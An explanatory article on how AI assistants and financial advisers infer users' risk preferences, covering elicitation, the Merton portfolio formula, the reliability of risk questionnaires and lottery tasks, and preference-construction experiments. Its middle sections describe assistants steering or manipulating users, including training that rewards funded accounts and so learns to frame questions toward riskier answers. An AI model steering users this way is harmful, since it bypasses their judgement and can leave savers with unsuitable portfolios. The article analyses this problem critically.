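# How AI assistants infer preferences that users cannot state, and how they may shape them

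## What does it mean to infer a preference, and when does inferring become steering?

To infer a preference is to estimate what a person wants, based on what she says, what she has done, or what people like her usually choose. Human advisers do this, as do recommender systems (which choose the films, posts or products a user sees) and AI assistants built on large language models. The task is difficult because people often don't know what they want in the detail a decision needs. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for investment risk, because regulators require financial advisers to find out how much risk a client will accept.

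Suppose a saver has $100,000 in a bank account and asks an assistant how much of it to put in stocks. The answer depends on how much risk she wants to take. She says some, but not too much. She can't be more precise because she has never had to put a number on it and doesn't know what a sensible number would be. The assistant still has to recommend a percentage.

### Three routes to an answer

The most obvious way to learn her preference is to ask. Learning a preference by asking questions or offering choices is called elicitation, and the preference a person reports is a stated preference. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* that most people can say whether they like horror films, but an inexperienced investor may have no meaningful answer when an adviser asks if she prefers bonds or exchange-traded funds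 (baskets of assets that trade like a single share). The assistant therefore has to ask about something closer to her life, and the wording of the question then matters. She may well say no to "Could you live with losing $20,000 in a year?", which emphasizes a loss, and yes to "Would you accept some bad years for more money at retirement?", which emphasizes a gain, even though both questions can describe the same portfolio.

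Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from decades of experiments on wording and framing that eliciting a preference affects how it forms. A constructed preference takes shape as a person is asked about it, so it depends partly on the question. Psychologists disagree about how much of a preference exists beforehand.

The second route is to look at what the saver has done. A preference inferred from a person's choices is called a revealed preference, and the evidence can be trades, clicks or old conversations. Personal agents, which are assistants that act through a user's own accounts, can have plenty of this evidence. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that two of them, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, can reach emails, logins and calendar events. Suppose the saver's inbox holds a confirmation that she once sold a stock fund in the middle of a crash.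 She may have sold because she is a nervous investor, or because she had lost her job that month and needed money for rent. The right portfolio for her today depends on the reason, which the email doesn't show.

Inferring preferences from behaviour can also change them, even though the assistant asks no questions that might suggest an answer. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define manipulation, describes a feedback loop. A system learns a user's preferences and adapts its interaction to them; the new interaction influences her behaviour, and her behaviour influences her preferences. In the saver's case, the assistant takes the old sale as a sign of caution and fills her screen with bond funds. She buys one because those are the funds she sees. The assistant counts the purchase as more evidence of caution, and a year later she has come to think of herself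 as cautious. This is an argument about what can happen, and how strong the loop is in real systems is an empirical question.

Or the assistant can skip the inquiry and assume a default, such as 60% in stocks, that she is free to change. This is quick, and a relief to someone who dislikes the question. But if she leaves the figure alone, she may agree with it, intend to come back to it and never do, or have taken it for a considered recommendation. If the assistant logs her silence as a choice, it is treating its own guess as her revealed preference.

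### What the estimate is worth

"How much risk" can refer to risk tolerance or risk capacity. Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty and loss a person is willing to accept for a higher expected return. Risk capacity is how much loss she can afford. *Assessing suitability* (2011), from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's regulator, makes the same distinction when it refers to the risk a customer is "willing and able to take". It describes capacity for loss as the ability to absorb falls in the value of an investment, and tells advisers to take account of any loss that would materially damage the customer's standard of living. If the saver has no reserve beyond the $100,000 and her job is insecure, her capacity is low even if her tolerance is high. A rich but anxious person may have high capacity and low tolerance.

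Only tolerance is a preference. Capacity is mostly arithmetic about income, debts and dates, and an assistant with access to her accounts could estimate it reasonably well. The two are easy to confuse when interpreting her sale during the crash, because a sale she could not avoid looks just like one she wanted.

Economists put a number on the dislike of risk, the risk aversion coefficient, γ. A coin toss gives a feel for the scale. Imagine that the saver must either take a fair toss that wins or loses her $10,000, or pay to get out of it. In the standard model, with $100,000 to her name, she would pay up to $1,000 if her γ is 2 and nearly $2,000 if it is 4. The same number then fixes her portfolio:

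**stock share = (expected return above the safe rate) / (γ × variance)**

Variance is the square of volatility, the typical size of the yearly swing in returns. The formula goes back to work by the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson in 1969, and a set of notes from Johns Hopkins University, *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, derives it as a close approximation. The investor looks for the share that makes this quantity as large as possible:

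share × premium − γ × share² × variance / 2

The premium is the expected return above the safe rate. The first term is the reward for holding stocks, which grows in proportion to the share. The second is the penalty for risk, which grows with the square of the share, so each extra slice of stocks adds the same reward but a larger penalty than the last. The best share is where the next slice would add equal reward and penalty, which happens when the premium equals γ × share × variance. Dividing both sides by γ × variance gives the formula.

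If stocks have a premium of 5% and a volatility of 18%, the variance is 0.0324. With γ = 2, the saver should hold 0.05 / 0.0648, or about 77%, in stocks. With γ = 4, she should hold about 39%. A difference of $1,000 in what she would pay to avoid an imaginary coin toss therefore changes the amount she should hold in stocks by roughly $39,000. Measurements of risk tolerance contain a lot of random error, so a mistake of this size is plausible.

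Underestimating her γ does more harm than overestimating it. If her γ is really 4 and the assistant uses 2, she holds double her best share of stocks, the point at which the penalty for risk cancels the whole reward. By her own standards, she would do as well with no stocks at all. If her γ is really 2 and the assistant uses 4, she holds half her best share and still gets three-quarters of the available benefit.

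The 77% figure is not a reliable answer for a real person, because the model leaves out wages and every risk except the investment itself, including health bills. The formula therefore omits most of what makes up risk capacity. The market inputs are also uncertain. Another version of *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* uses a premium of 8% and a volatility of 20%, which would put the same saver, with γ = 2, entirely in stocks. Cochrane (2021), in *Portfolios for Long-Term Investors*, writes that academics regard Merton's framework as the settled answer while practitioners almost entirely ignore it, partly because expected returns are so hard to measure and the results so sensitive to them. Despite these problems, halving the estimate of γ still doubles the recommended holding of stocks. An adviser who has never seen the formula also gives bolder clients more stocks, so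 anything that makes a client sound bolder changes the advice.

### Informing, shaping, steering, manipulating

An assistant has to interact with the saver to learn her tolerance for risk, and the interaction can change that tolerance. Not every such change is objectionable.

Informing means giving her true, relevant facts and letting her draw the conclusion. Based on the figures above, for example, an all-stock portfolio would trail the safe rate by at least 13 percentage points in about one year out of six. After hearing that, she may want fewer stocks even if her taste for risk hasn't changed, because she better understands the risk she would be taking.

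Shaping is broader and covers any change in a person's preference that the interaction causes, good or bad, intended or not. Over several weeks the assistant takes the saver through the history of past crashes and recoveries, and bad years gradually stop frightening her. Someone else might come out of the same conversations more cautious. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging the ethics of influence, starts from the position that influence is acceptable unless some particular property makes it wrong. That seems the right starting point, since otherwise even teaching would need a special justification. Kanwal and Tran give the example of public health, where institutions deliberately try to change people's preferences, such as those about smoking. An adviser who talks a client out of selling in a panic is doing much the same.

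Shaping becomes steering when it systematically favours an outcome set by the system, its operator or its training objective. Steering also includes pushing on a choice directly without changing the preference. Suppose the company behind the assistant earns more from stock funds, and the assistant always opens with the question about retirement and never with the one about losing $20,000. No saver hears anything false, but across thousands of savers the answers lean towards stock funds. Sheldon Mills, who led a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the current UK regulator, warns in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026) that an interface can look like neutral help while the system behind it optimises for engagement, sales or revenue. Firms already use defaults, friction and prompts in this way, and AI could work out which of them is most effective on each customer.

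Manipulation is steering that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. The assistant would be manipulating the saver if it told her that parents who leave their money in cash are letting their children down, and that she should decide tonight. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists guilt among the everyday tactics, along with charm, exaggeration and stirring up an emotion that makes an option look better than it is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if the listener accepts them after scrutiny. It also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Suppose the saver's γ is 2, she was going to hold 39% in stocks, and guilt pushes her to 77%. She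 now has the right portfolio by the formula, but the assistant has still wronged her because her own judgement played no part in the change.

She could finish with the same 77% in all four cases. Someone who sees only that figure cannot tell which case occurred without some idea of what she would have chosen after a different conversation.

### Why nobody has to intend it

For systems that learn, steering should include influence that nobody intended, since limiting the word to deliberate cases would miss much of what matters. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. A recommender system rewarded for engagement can therefore have an incentive to make its users more predictable, even if no designer thought of it, because predictable users are easier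 to keep engaged.

The same could happen to the saver. Suppose a developer trains the assistant on a harmless-looking signal, whether users go on to open and fund an account. Training tries many ways of asking about risk and reinforces those that more often lead to a funded account. If the retirement question does slightly better than the loss question, the assistant will come to favour it, and savers will appear more willing to take risks than they otherwise would. The developer never chose that result and may never notice it. An assistant could also learn to steer users by imitation. Carroll and colleagues note that language models trained on internet text seem to pick up persuasive and manipulative habits from the people who wrote it.

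They note that a system may fail to act on an incentive to manipulate because it had too little data or training, and that a system with no such incentive could behave manipulatively by chance. They also report a disagreement over intent. Some definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to act intentionally, but one they review, written with language models in mind, does not. The requirement is hard to apply to an AI system because researchers do not agree on what would show that a model was planning its effect on someone. But an auditor can at least look for a lean in the answers of thousands of savers.

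If steering doesn't require intention, then it is very common. Even a cautious default that a pension scheme adopts for its members' good counts as steering. Calling something steering therefore doesn't establish that anyone has done wrong. That depends on other things, such as whether the saver knew about the influence, whether it bypassed her reasoning, and whether it left her worse off.

A developer who scores an assistant on how well its advice matches what users say they want may fail to detect steering. The assistant can earn the same high score by adapting its advice to users' preferences or by influencing users to prefer what it advises.

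### Agents that act on the answer

Until recently, an assistant's estimate of what a user wants usually became a suggestion on a screen, but assistants are quickly starting to act on these estimates themselves. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to the $20 tier in December. Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and they compete with Muse and with an agent from a startup called Instinct. Agents can also invest. Mills reports that Robinhood and Public, two investment platforms, let American customers connect their own agents and have them trade on criteria the customer sets.

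The saver faces the same problem when she sets those criteria. She has to give the agent a goal, and "some risk, but not too much" leaves the agent to choose the number. She can object to a recommendation of 77% when she reads it, but if the agent has already bought the funds, she learns what preference it inferred from her account statement. Mills expects people who only approve or observe an agent's actions to be less likely to notice poor treatment, though he adds that an agent independent of the firms selling the products could protect its user by filtering out manipulative prompts.

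For the same review, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults. Among those who had carried out any financial task, 16% used AI for financial services, mainly to get information or suggestions. Of all respondents, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI in future that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations. Fewer said this about an AI that acts but asks permission each time (30%) or one that acts by itself within goals set in advance (20%).

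## How reliable are people's answers about risk?

An agent that buys funds based on one estimate of a user's attitude to risk needs that estimate to be roughly right. Researchers have measured attitudes to risk for more than sixty years, often testing the same people twice, so they know a fair amount about the size of the error. A single question has a lot of error, a single gamble has more, and a long questionnaire has much less than either. Questionnaires and gambles also often give different estimates for the same person.

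### A question, a gamble and a count

The most direct way to measure people's risk tolerance is to ask them about themselves. FinaMetrica, an Australian company, sells advisers a 25-question test that gives each client a score out of 100. *Does financial risk tolerance change over time?* (Kuzniak and Grable, 2017) reproduces two of the questions. In one, clients rate their willingness to take financial risk compared with other people, in seven steps from "extremely low risk taker" to "extremely high risk taker". In the other, they say how easily they adapt when things go wrong financially.

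A lottery task replaces the question with a choice, usually for real money. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, offered 198 students in Innsbruck these six coin tosses and asked each student to pick one:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Average prize | γ for which it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €9.00 | €9.00 | €9.00 | above 3 |
| 2 | €7.50 | €12.00 | €9.75 | 1 to 3 |
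| 3 | €6.00 | €15.00 | €10.50 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 4 | €4.50 | €18.00 | €11.25 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 5 | €3.00 | €21.00 | €12.00 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 6 | €0.00 | €24.00 | €12.00 | 0 or below |

The last column follows from the standard model if only the prizes count and the student's other money does not. The ranges are approximate and poorly suited to investment decisions. With the market figures used earlier (a 5% premium and 18% volatility), anyone with a γ below about 1.5 would hold only stocks. Options 3 to 6 therefore separate people who would all get the same portfolio, while option 2 groups together people whose portfolios would range from all stocks to about half stocks.

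Researchers can also count the risky things people report having done. A typical question is how many times someone had an alcoholic drink in the last seven days.

### How much of an answer is noise?

The saver might answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday because she slept badly, read it another way or ticked the wrong box. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that doesn't come from such random error. A test with a reliability of 1 would rank people identically every time, provided nobody had changed, while a test with a reliability of 0 would rank them by chance.

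The difficulty is that people do change. If the saver scores 55 this year and 45 in five years, she may have become more cautious or the test may be noisy. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, separated the two by looking at how the agreement between repeated tests fades with time. They collected 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents, and computed 74,264 correlations between one round of a survey and another. They then fitted a curve, which can be written like this:

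**retest correlation = reliability × (1 − change × (1 − stability^years))**

"Change" is the share of the reliable differences between people that can shift over time. "Stability" is how much of that share carries over from one year to the next. If no time passes, the bracket equals 1 and the correlation equals the reliability. Noise therefore lowers the whole curve, while real change makes it slope downwards. For example, if reliability is 0.61, half of the reliable differences can change, and 80% of that half carries over each year, then two tests on the same day would correlate at 0.61 and two tests five years apart at about 0.40. The curve would level off near 0.3.

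Self-reports of willingness to take risks had an average reliability of 0.61, and counts of risky acts had 0.60. The average was 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as lotteries and a game in which people pump up a balloon that may burst. Tasks about investment were slightly more reliable, at 0.33. Among the counts, reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for questions about ethics.

The types of measure differed much less in the slope of the curve than in its starting height. All of them showed some real change and a good deal of long-term stability. Answers to lottery tasks look so erratic mainly because the tasks are noisy, and there is little sign that the attitude behind them changes faster than the attitudes behind the other measures.

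The 0.61 also understates how reliable self-reports can be, because most of those in the data consist of one question. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several questions were considerably more reliable. This doesn't apply to lottery tasks, most of which already combine several choices.

### The error in one person's score

Reliability describes a whole group, but an adviser or an assistant has one client at a time. The standard error of measurement converts reliability into points on the client's own score:

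**standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)**

Scores on FinaMetrica's scale average 50, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 10 points. If a test with that spread has a reliability of 0.61, its standard error is 10 × √0.39, or 6.2 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% band of about 12 points in either direction, and random error would keep about 95 out of 100 scores within it.

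| Reliability | Where it comes from | Standard error | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | average behavioural task | 8.7 | ±17 |
| 0.33 | average investment task | 8.2 | ±16 |
| 0.61 | average self-report, mostly one question | 6.2 | ±12 |
| 0.90 | very good long questionnaire | 3.2 | ±6 |

If the saver scores 50 and the test's reliability is 0.61, her band runs from 38 to 62. More than three-quarters of all test-takers would score in that range, so the assistant has learned that she probably isn't at either extreme. With a reliability of 0.90, the band runs from 44 to 56 and contains a little under half of test-takers. This is more useful, but still too wide to choose between portfolios that differ by a few percentage points.

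Grable (2017), in *Financial Risk Tolerance*, gives the example of an adviser who tests a client's risk tolerance every year, gets scores of 75, 71, 82, 69 and 75, and worries about the swings. But the test has a reliability of 0.65, which gives each score a margin of error of about ±12 points. All five scores fall within 12 points of 75, so the client's risk tolerance may not have changed at all.

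Comparing two scores requires a wider band because both contain error. The multiplier becomes 1.96 × √2, or 2.77. (Grable describes this multiplier as giving a 99% interval, but it gives the 95% band for a difference.) For this client, two scores would have to differ by more than 16 points before noise became an unlikely explanation. An adviser who saw only the fall from 82 to 69 could easily move him into a more cautious portfolio because of a 13-point change that may be only noise.

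Asking more questions helps because the errors partly cancel. Grable cites a calculation in which a 15-question test with a reliability of 0.71 needs ten more questions to reach 0.80. By the same formula, it would take six questions as good as the average self-report to reach about 0.90, or 27 average behavioural tasks. Both figures are optimistic, because a bad mood can affect every answer given in one sitting, and errors of that kind don't cancel. But they suggest that an assistant would learn more from a few plain questions than from an elaborate behavioural task.

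The questions also have to measure risk tolerance. A client who has already set her retirement date will answer very consistently when an adviser asks when she'll start withdrawing money, but her answer doesn't show how willing she is to accept losses. Grable examines five typical questions from advisers' forms and finds that only one measures tolerance reasonably well. It asks what the client would do if her stocks lost 57% of their value, and even there, he adds, little evidence shows that people can forecast their own behaviour. Wahl and Kirchler (2020), in *RIsk SCreening on the Financial Market*, complain that many advisers use short scales that fall below the minimum standards of psychological testing, and offer their own questionnaire as a remedy.

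### Do people keep the same score?

The best evidence that risk tolerance is stable over time comes from long commercial questionnaires. Kuzniak and Grable studied 9,692 people in Australia, Britain and the United States who took FinaMetrica's test twice between 2010 and 2014, on average a little over two years apart. The average score rose by 0.63 points. Kuzniak and Grable counted a score as changed if it moved by more than about 6 points, so they classed 76% of people as stable, 14% as more tolerant and 10% as less tolerant.

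About 24% of people crossed the 6-point limit, but if anything, that figure overstates how many changed. The limit is the band for one score, based on a reported reliability of 0.89, and the comparison involves two scores. Noise alone would push about 17% of people past it even if nobody's risk tolerance had changed. The published averages and spreads also imply a correlation of about 0.79 between the first and second scores. Dividing that by 0.89 to remove the noise gives a correlation of roughly 0.89, so people's rankings changed very little over two years.

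The reported reliability measures how well answers agree within a single sitting. It leaves out errors caused by things that last all day, such as a gloomy mood, so the test's true reliability is probably lower and people's underlying risk tolerance even steadier than estimated. But the participants were mostly people seeking financial advice, with an average age of nearly 58, and markets were generally favourable during the study. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a 25-year-old would answer in the middle of a crash.

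Kuzniak and Grable suggest that advisers closely monitor clients whose first score is very high or very low, because those scores changed more. The lowest scorers rose from about 30 to about 35 on average. Part of that change is due to noise, since extreme scores tend to include some chance error in that direction, which doesn't repeat at the next test.

Other retest studies also found that risk tolerance is fairly stable. *A longitudinal study of financial risk tolerance* (Van de Venter, Michayluk and Davey, 2012) followed individuals for five years and found relatively small changes from one year to the next. According to Radar's *The intertemporal persistence of Risk Tolerance Scores*, first scores explained more than 60% of the differences in retest scores, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.8. FinaMetrica also argues for stability in ThinkAdvisor's *10 Myths About Risk Tolerance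 and How to Accurately Measure It* (2015), citing average monthly scores since 1999 and six studies over ten years, two of which covered the market turmoil of 2007–2009. The monthly averages are weak evidence because each comes from different people, and an average can stay level while individuals' scores rise and fall.

Much of this research comes from people with an interest in the answer. FinaMetrica supplied the data for Kuzniak and Grable's study, and Davey co-founded the company. In 1999, Grable and Ruth Lytton developed a 13-question test that a software firm offers to advisers (PreciseFP, *RTQ*, 2018). A firm that sells risk scores would rather its customers believed the scores stay valid. Still, the commercial results fit with those of Bagaïni and colleagues, who used public survey data and also found that the reliable part of self-reports changes slowly. The conflict of interest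 is a reason for more independent retests of the products, but I would be surprised if they overturned the general finding.

Some people answer questions about risk less consistently than others. CFA Institute's *Trusting Clients’ Financial Risk Tolerance Survey Scores (Summary)* (2019) describes a study by Hartnett, Gerrans and Faff of 3,110 clients who took a 25-question test at least twice. Clients whose answers conflicted within one sitting also tended to get less stable scores later. The least consistent fifth stood out, and changes in their circumstances didn't readily explain why. The researchers recommend that advisers test those clients again. An automated adviser could check for conflicting answers as soon as a client finishes the test.

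### The same people on different measures

A person can get nearly the same score on a risk questionnaire every year and still make lottery choices that suggest a different attitude to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues computed 65,432 correlations between measures that the same people had completed in the same survey round, and the average was 0.17. Correlations between measures of the same type averaged 0.41 for self-reports, 0.21 for counts of risky behaviour and 0.20 for behavioural tasks. Between measures of different types, the correlation was about 0.1 or lower. How someone describes their attitude to risk is therefore almost no help in predicting which gamble they will choose.

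Noise explains some of this, since two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they capture the same trait. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, describe the usual correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For self-reports and behavioural tasks, this raises the correlation from 0.1 to about 0.26, so the two would correlate only weakly even with perfect instruments.

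It is less clear whether noise explains the weak correlations between tasks. Applying the correction to the averages raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.80, which would suggest that the tasks measure much the same thing, but badly. However, Zhu and colleagues also report results from a study of eight tasks that correlated with one another at less than 0.10, even though each task's correlation with itself six months later was between 0.29 and 0.63. Noise can't explain a gap that wide. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

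Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave the same people six different tasks and called the disagreement between the results the "risk elicitation puzzle". As Holzmeister and Stefan report, people's choices varied substantially from task to task, even after accounting for measurement error and skill with numbers. Individuals also did not follow a single theory of choice across the tasks. Measures can disagree even on whether someone is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. In a comparison by Grüner and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, any two of three common measures put only 55% to 56% of people in the same one of these categories.

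Holzmeister and Stefan wanted to know whether people notice when their choices about risk are inconsistent. Besides the six coin tosses, their students completed two lists of choices between gambles or sure amounts, and a game with 100 boxes. Each box they collected was worth €0.50, but one hid a bomb that wiped out their earnings from the game. For each pair of tasks, the researchers checked whether a single value of γ, the measure of risk aversion, could explain both choices. On average, it could for 2.8 of a student's six pairs, compared with 1.3 if students had chosen at random. The results were similar to those of a simulation that drew each task's choices independently from the group's actual choices, suggesting that a student's choice in one task did little to predict her choice in another.

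After every task, the students saw their decision again and rated how risky it was. Their ratings closely matched their choices, with higher ratings in tasks where they took more risk. Students who were better with numbers or understood the tasks better were no more consistent. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that people took different risks deliberately and should not be called "inconsistent".

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The students rated each choice after making it, while they could still see it, so a student could recognize a decision as risky without having intended to take more risk than before. Nobody asked them whether their four decisions were consistent with each other. But the ratings do rule out that students thought they were taking the same risk every time.

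### How far "unstable" is the right word

Economists have long known that people will choose a safer bet over a riskier one and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Many took this as proof that stable preferences don't exist. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise in people's answers can produce the same pattern. If 100 people all slightly prefer the safer bet and choosing is fairly easy, 80 of them may choose it. If naming a price is harder and they make more mistakes, perhaps only 60 will price it higher. The two methods give different results although nobody's preference has changed.

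O'Donoghue and colleagues reexamined 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions, only 20% differed significantly from what stable preferences and noise could produce. In a second set of 424 experiments, 12% did. However, the second set recorded choices and prices from the same people, which allowed a more powerful test. That test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, though wrong assumptions about the shape of the noise could also explain the rejections. Choosing made people look more cautious than pricing did in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half, so an assistant can't correct for the method by adding a fixed number of points.

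A single answer about risk can fairly be called unstable, but risk tolerance measured by a long questionnaire is more stable, since most people keep roughly the same position for years. Two measures can also disagree even when each gives stable results. For example, someone may score high on a questionnaire and play safe in a lottery, year after year. No single number describes her risk tolerance on both, and some psychologists would say that she has no such number until somebody asks her about risk.

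Others think a common core exists. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, combined 39 measures and found evidence of a general, stable factor. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* gives the factor's reliability as 0.85 over six months in a group of 109 people. But Holzmeister and Stefan point out that the factor explains much of what people say in questionnaires and less of what they do in experiments. It is good evidence that stated willingness to take risks is a lasting trait, but it doesn't show that the lottery task is reliable.

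### Why behaviour is not automatically better evidence

Measured reliability is higher for what people say about risk than for what they choose in lottery tasks, even when real money is involved. Mistakes in these tasks can also look like preferences. Four of the six coin tosses in the table are best only for someone who dislikes risk, so a student who picked at random would look risk-averse two times out of three. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* accounts for this bias when comparing tasks. An assistant that overlooked it could wrongly conclude that a confused client is cautious.

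Unlike stock markets, lotteries also state the odds. People's attitudes to unknown odds seem even harder to measure. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which 85% of participants kept the same attitude to known risks over two months, but only 57% did so for unknown ones. They also ran their own tests with unknown or disputed odds and repeated them nine days later. The correlations between the two rounds ranged from 0.20 to 0.56.

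Counts of real risky acts are more reliable, but they reflect more than risk tolerance. A person without a car can't drive recklessly, and a heavy smoker may be addicted. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they did various risky things. General willingness to take risks predicted the total on its own, but no longer did so once the analysis included impulsivity and the desire for excitement. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor. A long record of risky trades could likewise belong to an investor who accepts losses calmly or to one who acts before thinking, and the two need different advice.

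None of these studies tested the trades, emails and account histories that a personal agent can read. Such records may well be more reliable than a lottery because they contain more decisions, but having more decisions only reduces random error. If the saver sells stocks every January to pay a tax bill, ten years of sales will give a consistent but wrong picture of her risk tolerance.

The most useful study would measure people's attitudes to risk in several ways and then test which measure best predicted what they did with their savings, including during a market crash. Bagaïni and colleagues found evidence that some self-reports are predictive, but they found few studies of this kind.

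## Do people have the preference before they are asked?

Some psychologists say that people have no precise attitude to risk until somebody asks about it. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments in which the way of asking changes the answer. Slovic reviewed this work in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) and concluded that people often form preferences on the spot when a choice is important, complicated or unfamiliar, such as one about jobs, homes, surgery or gambles.

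Some economists think instead that people have stable preferences and need practice to find out what they are. The difference matters if an assistant is meant to avoid steering users. A leading question can distort an existing preference, but when a user has no preference yet, every question helps to form one.

### Preferences made on the spot

In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. They offered players pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

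| Bet | Chance of winning | Amount won | Amount lost otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | +9 chips |

Players first chose between the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Choosing one option and then pricing the other higher is called a preference reversal.

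A preference reversal can cost money. Suppose a player prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but values the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $4, and will trade at those prices. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $4, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3. She has lost $1 and has no bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people persisted in preferring one bet while putting a higher price on the other.

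O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that random error can produce some reversals, but it is hard to see how error alone would split players evenly when they choose and about seven to one when they name prices. Slovic thinks that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, because it is also in money, and don't reduce it enough for the small chance of winning. When he and his colleagues replaced some of the money prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The saver could also reverse her preference if one assistant asked her to choose between two portfolios and another asked what she would pay for a guarantee against losses.

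The starting point can also be a number that has nothing to do with the product. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec turned the last two digits of business students' social security numbers into prices and asked the students whether they would buy various products at those prices. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the three researchers report that the fifth of students with the lowest numbers then valued a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, while the fifth with the highest valued it at $27.91.

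In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that once students had given one price, their later prices were consistent with it. They conclude that such answers can look as if they came from stable preferences when they did not. If an assistant's first question mentions 60% in stocks, a saver might settle on 55% and then sensibly lower the figure for money she needs sooner. Checking her answers for contradictions would not reveal that the first question had influenced them.

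The effect of arbitrary numbers is probably smaller than the wine prices suggest. Maniadis combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, weaker than early studies had reported. Paying participants according to their answers made no discernible difference to its size.

People will defend a choice they never made. In 2005, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed pairs of photographs of women to 120 people and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used a card trick to swap in the other one. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had picked a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

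Choice blindness is good evidence that people can be wrong about their reasons, but weaker evidence that they had no preference. Someone may really like one face more and still miss the switch, particularly when the choice has no consequences. The accepted choice may also affect later ones. *Does choice change preferences* cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues among the evidence that people come to like what they choose. An assistant could accidentally cause something similar by wrongly telling the saver that she was "comfortable with large losses" last month. She may accept the summary and find reasons for it.

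### Preferences uncovered by practice

Preference reversals threatened the economic theory of choice, which assumes that people can rank their options and that the ranking doesn't depend on how they are asked. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the psychologists' results as applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. Reversals remained common even after they added monetary incentives, let people say that they liked both bets equally, controlled for the order of the tasks and for money won during the experiment, and had economists run the sessions.

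Plott (1996) later defended stable preferences in a different way. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but make mistakes in unfamiliar tasks. On this view, with enough incentive, feedback and practice, people make fewer mistakes and their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along. Inexperience with the task would then explain the casino players' choices.

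Practice removes preference reversals under some conditions. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes experiments by Chu and Chu that forced inconsistent participants through losing trades like the one above. Participants quickly became consistent and stayed so with new pairs of bets. But Loomes and colleagues point out that, outside confidence tricks, people rarely lose money within minutes of contradicting themselves. In their own markets, which did not punish inconsistency this way, repetition reduced the usual gap between what people will pay for something and what they will sell it for, but it did not reduce preference reversals.

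People's answers can also become stable for reasons other than discovering a preference they already had. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested this with a drink that nobody had a ready price for, half vinegar and half Lucozade. He divided 200 students at random into 32 small markets. In each of six rounds, students stated how much money they would need to drink 60 ml. The middle amount set the price, and everyone who had asked for less drank the mixture and was paid that price.

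If the students were discovering their own tastes, the average bid should have stayed about the same from market to market, because chance had decided who was in which. The rival idea was that students unsure of their own price would borrow the one they had just seen. In its simplest form:

**next bid = last bid + pull × (last price − last bid)**

With a pull of 0.5, a student who asked for £1.00 and then saw a price of 60p would ask for 80p in the next round. Each market would then drift towards its own price. In the first round, the market a student was in explained 17% of the variation in bids, when chance alone would produce about 16%. By the sixth round it explained 57%. Students' bids had moved closer to those of others in their market. Someone watching only one market could easily have mistaken this for students finding out what they wanted.

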